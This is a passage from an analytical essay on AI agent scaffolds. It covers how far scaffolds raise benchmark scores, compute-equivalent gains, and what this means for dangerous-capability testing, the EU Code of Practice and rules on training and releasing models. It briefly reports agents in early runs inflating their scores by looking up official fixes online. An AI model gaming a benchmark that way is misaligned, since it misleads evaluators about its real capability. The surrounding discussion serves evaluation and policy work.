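But 31 of the 57 scaffolds contained a program that used rules to work out some answers. Qian and colleagues could trace the source of each answer in 18 runs. In one of these runs, code and rules answered all 3,900 questions and scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that score, so a much weaker model would have scored the same. In the best run, code and rules answered 86% of the questions.

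Across the 18 runs, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code and rules answered (a correlation of 0.72). Part of that correlation probably reflects which model built the scaffold, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the two best builders, produced almost all of the runs with the highest shares. One scaffold built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.0% accuracy while leaving more than half of the questions to the target.

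Qian and colleagues say that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that the target has but doesn't use reliably, and also that the builder acts as a compiler, turning its own understanding of the task into a program. The first description can't apply to questions that the target never saw. Qian and colleagues don't regard using regularities found in a small sample as cheating, because finding them is part of the builder's skill. That is reasonable if the score measures the builder, but it would be misleading as a score for GPT-5.4-mini.

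The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself support the exposure reading better. They gained 22 points when it worked in the coding tool Cursor and 17 in Codex, compared with 27 and 31 for scaffolds that other models built there. GPT-5.4-mini had no help from a stronger model, so it could achieve between half and four-fifths of the typical gain with its own weights, given practice questions with answers, more computation and the chance to write code.

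One of the four benchmarks, BigToM, shows how hard it can be to choose between readings. Its questions have two possible answers, and with a plain prompt GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Yet Gemini scored 98% on another of the benchmarks, which has three possible answers and asks about several characters' beliefs. Gemini probably had the ability BigToM requires, and something about the plain prompt or the questions hid it. Since many of the scaffolds answered BigToM questions by rule, the experiment doesn't show whether a better prompt would have been enough to reveal that ability.

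Scaffolds by the same five builders raised Gemini's score by 11.0 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 26.2. Gemini had less room to improve because it started at 76.1%, and the scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's failures (46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini). Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. Scaffolds made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly on tasks it already did well, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse.

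The builders also worked inside scaffolds, but moving a builder from Cursor to its own developer's coding tool changed the target's accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, which is within chance. Average results varied much more between builders, from 56.3% to 87.5%.

### When a scaffold adds something

These cases suggest that a scaffold adds capability when it gives the model knowledge, computation or another model's work that a minimal scaffold would not.

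The easiest way to detect knowledge in a scaffold is to change the task. With the same hand-built scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the scaffold held knowledge of the first game. General advice, such as reading every page of a list, is also knowledge, but it is closer to exposure because it helps on new tasks and a model can learn it, as the Harness-S experiments found.

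Computation is a matter of degree. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a scale for the gains from scaffolds, tools, prompts and cheap fine-tuning. They call it the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that developers train a model with an amount of computation C, and that the scaffold then raises its score. If a model without the scaffold would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, then

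compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One example from Davidson and colleagues is a program that has a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the one that a second model, the verifier, rates highest. With this program, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that answered directly. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain is more than 26. But answering a question with the program took about 200 times as much computation, so the program replaced computation during training with computation during use. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and adding them usually took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

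These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that suited their methods. The scale also doesn't work for agents, because a model with no scaffold can't run code or browse the web, and no amount of training would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead. A minimal scaffold is therefore the natural baseline for deciding what counts as an addition, since anyone can build one and it supplies the same things to every model.

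By this test, some scaffolds produce very large gains without adding any capability. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The scaffold supplied no knowledge of the games and no second model, and the run cost less.

It remains disputable whether gains from extra computation should be credited to the model or the scaffold. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering also uses more computation to get a better result, and people credit that result to the model. It seems inconsistent to credit the scaffold when a program chooses among five attempts, but the model when one long answer considers five approaches. Reporting the computation used next to each score avoids the problem, since readers can then compare results at equal amounts of computation.

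### If gains shrink

If the gain over a minimal scaffold keeps shrinking, as it has on most of the coding benchmarks, a tester who runs a new model in a short loop with a command line will miss less of what it can do. Step-by-step prompting is a precedent. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would. Two years later, Meincke and colleagues found that telling reasoning models to think step by step made little difference.

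The best objection is that safety testers care about the largest gap on a dangerous task, which an average can hide. In Fan and colleagues' tests, stronger models gained more from context management than weaker ones, and a tester who used only ARC Prize's official scaffold would have badly underestimated Astra. A minimal scaffold is therefore a safe test only if it lets the model keep its notes and work past the end of its context window. Even then, it won't show what capability someone could add with expert knowledge or a second model.

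If scaffolding gains shrink, a short program would also be enough to turn a strong model into a capable agent, as mini-SWE-agent already is for many coding tasks. Rules on elaborate agent software would then be much less effective. If a rule covered only products with planning modules or teams of sub-agents, anyone with access to a strong model could avoid it by writing a simple agent in an afternoon.

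But most people will keep using finished products, whose code also prompts for confirmation before a deletion, keeps a log or limits which folders the agent may change. A rule requiring such controls would still affect most agents in use, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker who writes a bare loop.

Even when scores stay level, a scaffold can also change who can afford the work. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, the same money bought three times as much finished work in OpenCode as in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues report that a specialised scaffold sometimes reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price. They equate the largest of these savings with roughly two years of progress, because the price of a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. They warn that the specialised scaffolds may suit only the benchmarks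 they were built for. A regulator who watched only the highest scores would miss a scaffold that made an ability affordable to many more people.

Rules on training and releasing weights should become more effective if agents get their skills from training. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that monitoring large training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards. They noted that few organisations could pay the tens of millions of dollars it took to train GPT-4, but many could add a tool or a scaffold to a trained model. This argument weakens as the gains from scaffolds shrink.

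A separate criticism of rules based on training would remain whether or not scaffolds add much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance criticised this threshold for catching too many models, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the guidance for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They recommended updating the threshold and exploring others that take capability into account.

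Absorption can also happen long after the large training run, which I would rate the most serious problem for rules on training.

Thangarajah and colleagues got a 10-point gain by fine-tuning on a few hundred recorded runs, far less data than the original training used. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do the same. A rule on the original training run would not cover this fine-tuning, just as it would not cover a new scaffold. Rules on release cover it better, because a developer that keeps its weights private also controls who can fine-tune them.

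Proposals to allow only tool-like models, which answer requests but don't pursue goals on their own, face a related difficulty. If making an agent required an elaborate scaffold, a developer could sell the model as a tool and regulators could concentrate on scaffolds. But if training has absorbed the scaffold's functions into the weights, the model behind a chat or coding product has already learned to try things, check the results and carry on, and a short loop is enough to bring out this behavior. Labeling the product a tool then reveals little about whether the model can act as an agent.

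The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the ability to use tools and to operate autonomously among a model's capabilities. It lists access to tools and the level of human oversight separately, as conditions that surround the model. A tool-only rule that restricts access would control those conditions but leave the capabilities unchanged. To restrict the capabilities themselves, a regulator would have to run each model in a minimal scaffold and limit the tasks it may complete. That test is inexpensive, but training a model to write and run code teaches much of the same behaviour, so a strict limit could also rule out many useful tools.

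### If gains persist

If good scaffolds instead keep adding a lot, as the Binding Constraint Thesis suggests they will on long tasks, a score would describe a particular model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. Starace calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional estimates". Gundlach and colleagues conclude that leaderboard testers should fix the scaffold people will actually use if they want to show how models will do in ordinary use. To show the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds and report the best result.

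The evidence doesn't go so far as to make comparing models impossible. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the agents stable. Gundlach and colleagues found substantial reordering on most of their benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because changing the scaffold easily reorders models of similar strength, while large differences survive the change, as they did in *ShellBench*.

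A test before release therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later build a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating tests of dangerous capabilities this way, using the best available enhancements during the test, and adding a safety buffer so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level that causes concern. They cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Someone who made ten independent attempts at such a task would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so this buffer covers a user who keeps trying.

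METR's researchers also treat their time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace. They spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if a better scaffold would double a model's horizon, a test without it would understate the model's ability by about seven months of progress. By January 2026, according to METR (2026), horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. The same scaffold would then be worth about three and a half months of progress, so a fixed scaffolding gain matters less when models improve faster.

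A lower bound on capability can't show that a model is safe to release, and no test could show this if future scaffolds could always add more. A tester therefore needs to estimate how much more capability better scaffolds could add. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as enhancements are added, but they had too little data to measure this. One way to make the estimate is to have a strong model search for better scaffolds during the test, which took a few hours in *Meta-Harness*. Qian and colleagues' results suggest that such a search can find large gains when the tasks follow regular rules, though a scaffold tuned to a few test tasks may not work on others.

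A score can also be too high, as when agents in Liu and Han's early runs looked up official fixes online. It is a lower bound on capability only if the tasks are sound and the model has no access to the answers. A co-author of METR's original paper also warns that many readers overstate the precision of its horizons, and that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

The EU's Code turns part of this reasoning into a commitment. Developers that sign it promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests, through means such as scaffolding, tools, computation during use and fine-tuning. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could do, as well as the scaffolds and tools expected in normal use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for abilities their tests missed. They must also update their report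 to the EU's AI Office if new tools, more computation during use or changes to the surrounding software materially undermine their case that the risks are acceptable.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight AI companies with the Code's elicitation terms. One method it records is a flexible limit on tokens in tests of hacking ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that testers need rigorous elicitation to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

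A developer can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet, and it may not know about many that do. The Code allows for this by limiting the duty to match other companies' software to integrations that the developer knows about. That can leave out scaffolds built privately, where a persistent scaffolding gain would be most worrying.

If builders add ability, they should bear part of the responsibility for what their agents do. The Code's safety chapter applies only to companies that provide models, but it asks them to consider foreseeable software around the model and to cooperate with the companies that build on it. The three readings suggest how to divide responsibility. A builder who fixes a format error has exposed an ability the released model already had, which the developer should have found. A builder who connects a model to laboratory robots, or writes expert knowledge of a dangerous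 process into the scaffold, has added something the developer may not have been able to foresee.

Sharing responsibility has drawbacks, because each party can blame the other and a small builder knows far less about the model than its developer does. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could watch how customers use their models and block risky enhancements. This would keep much of the responsibility with the party that knows the most, but it works only for models that run on the developer's own servers, because nobody can monitor downloaded weights this way.

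Persistent gains would also make scaffolds worth stealing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. If a scaffold works well with only one model, a thief needs both the scaffold and the model, so losing either one is less serious. If it works with any model, a leak could improve many models at once. The Code's security measures focus on protecting model weights, which makes sense if the weights hold most of the capability.

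Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they acknowledge that future models might design whatever tools they need as they go. They also think scaffolds are more likely to concentrate the AI industry than to open it up, because a company like Anthropic can train its model and scaffold together and outsiders can't. They call this speculation, and their data can't test it. The swaps with Claude Opus 5.5 give it little support so far, since Claude Code had no clear lead over a minimal scaffold.
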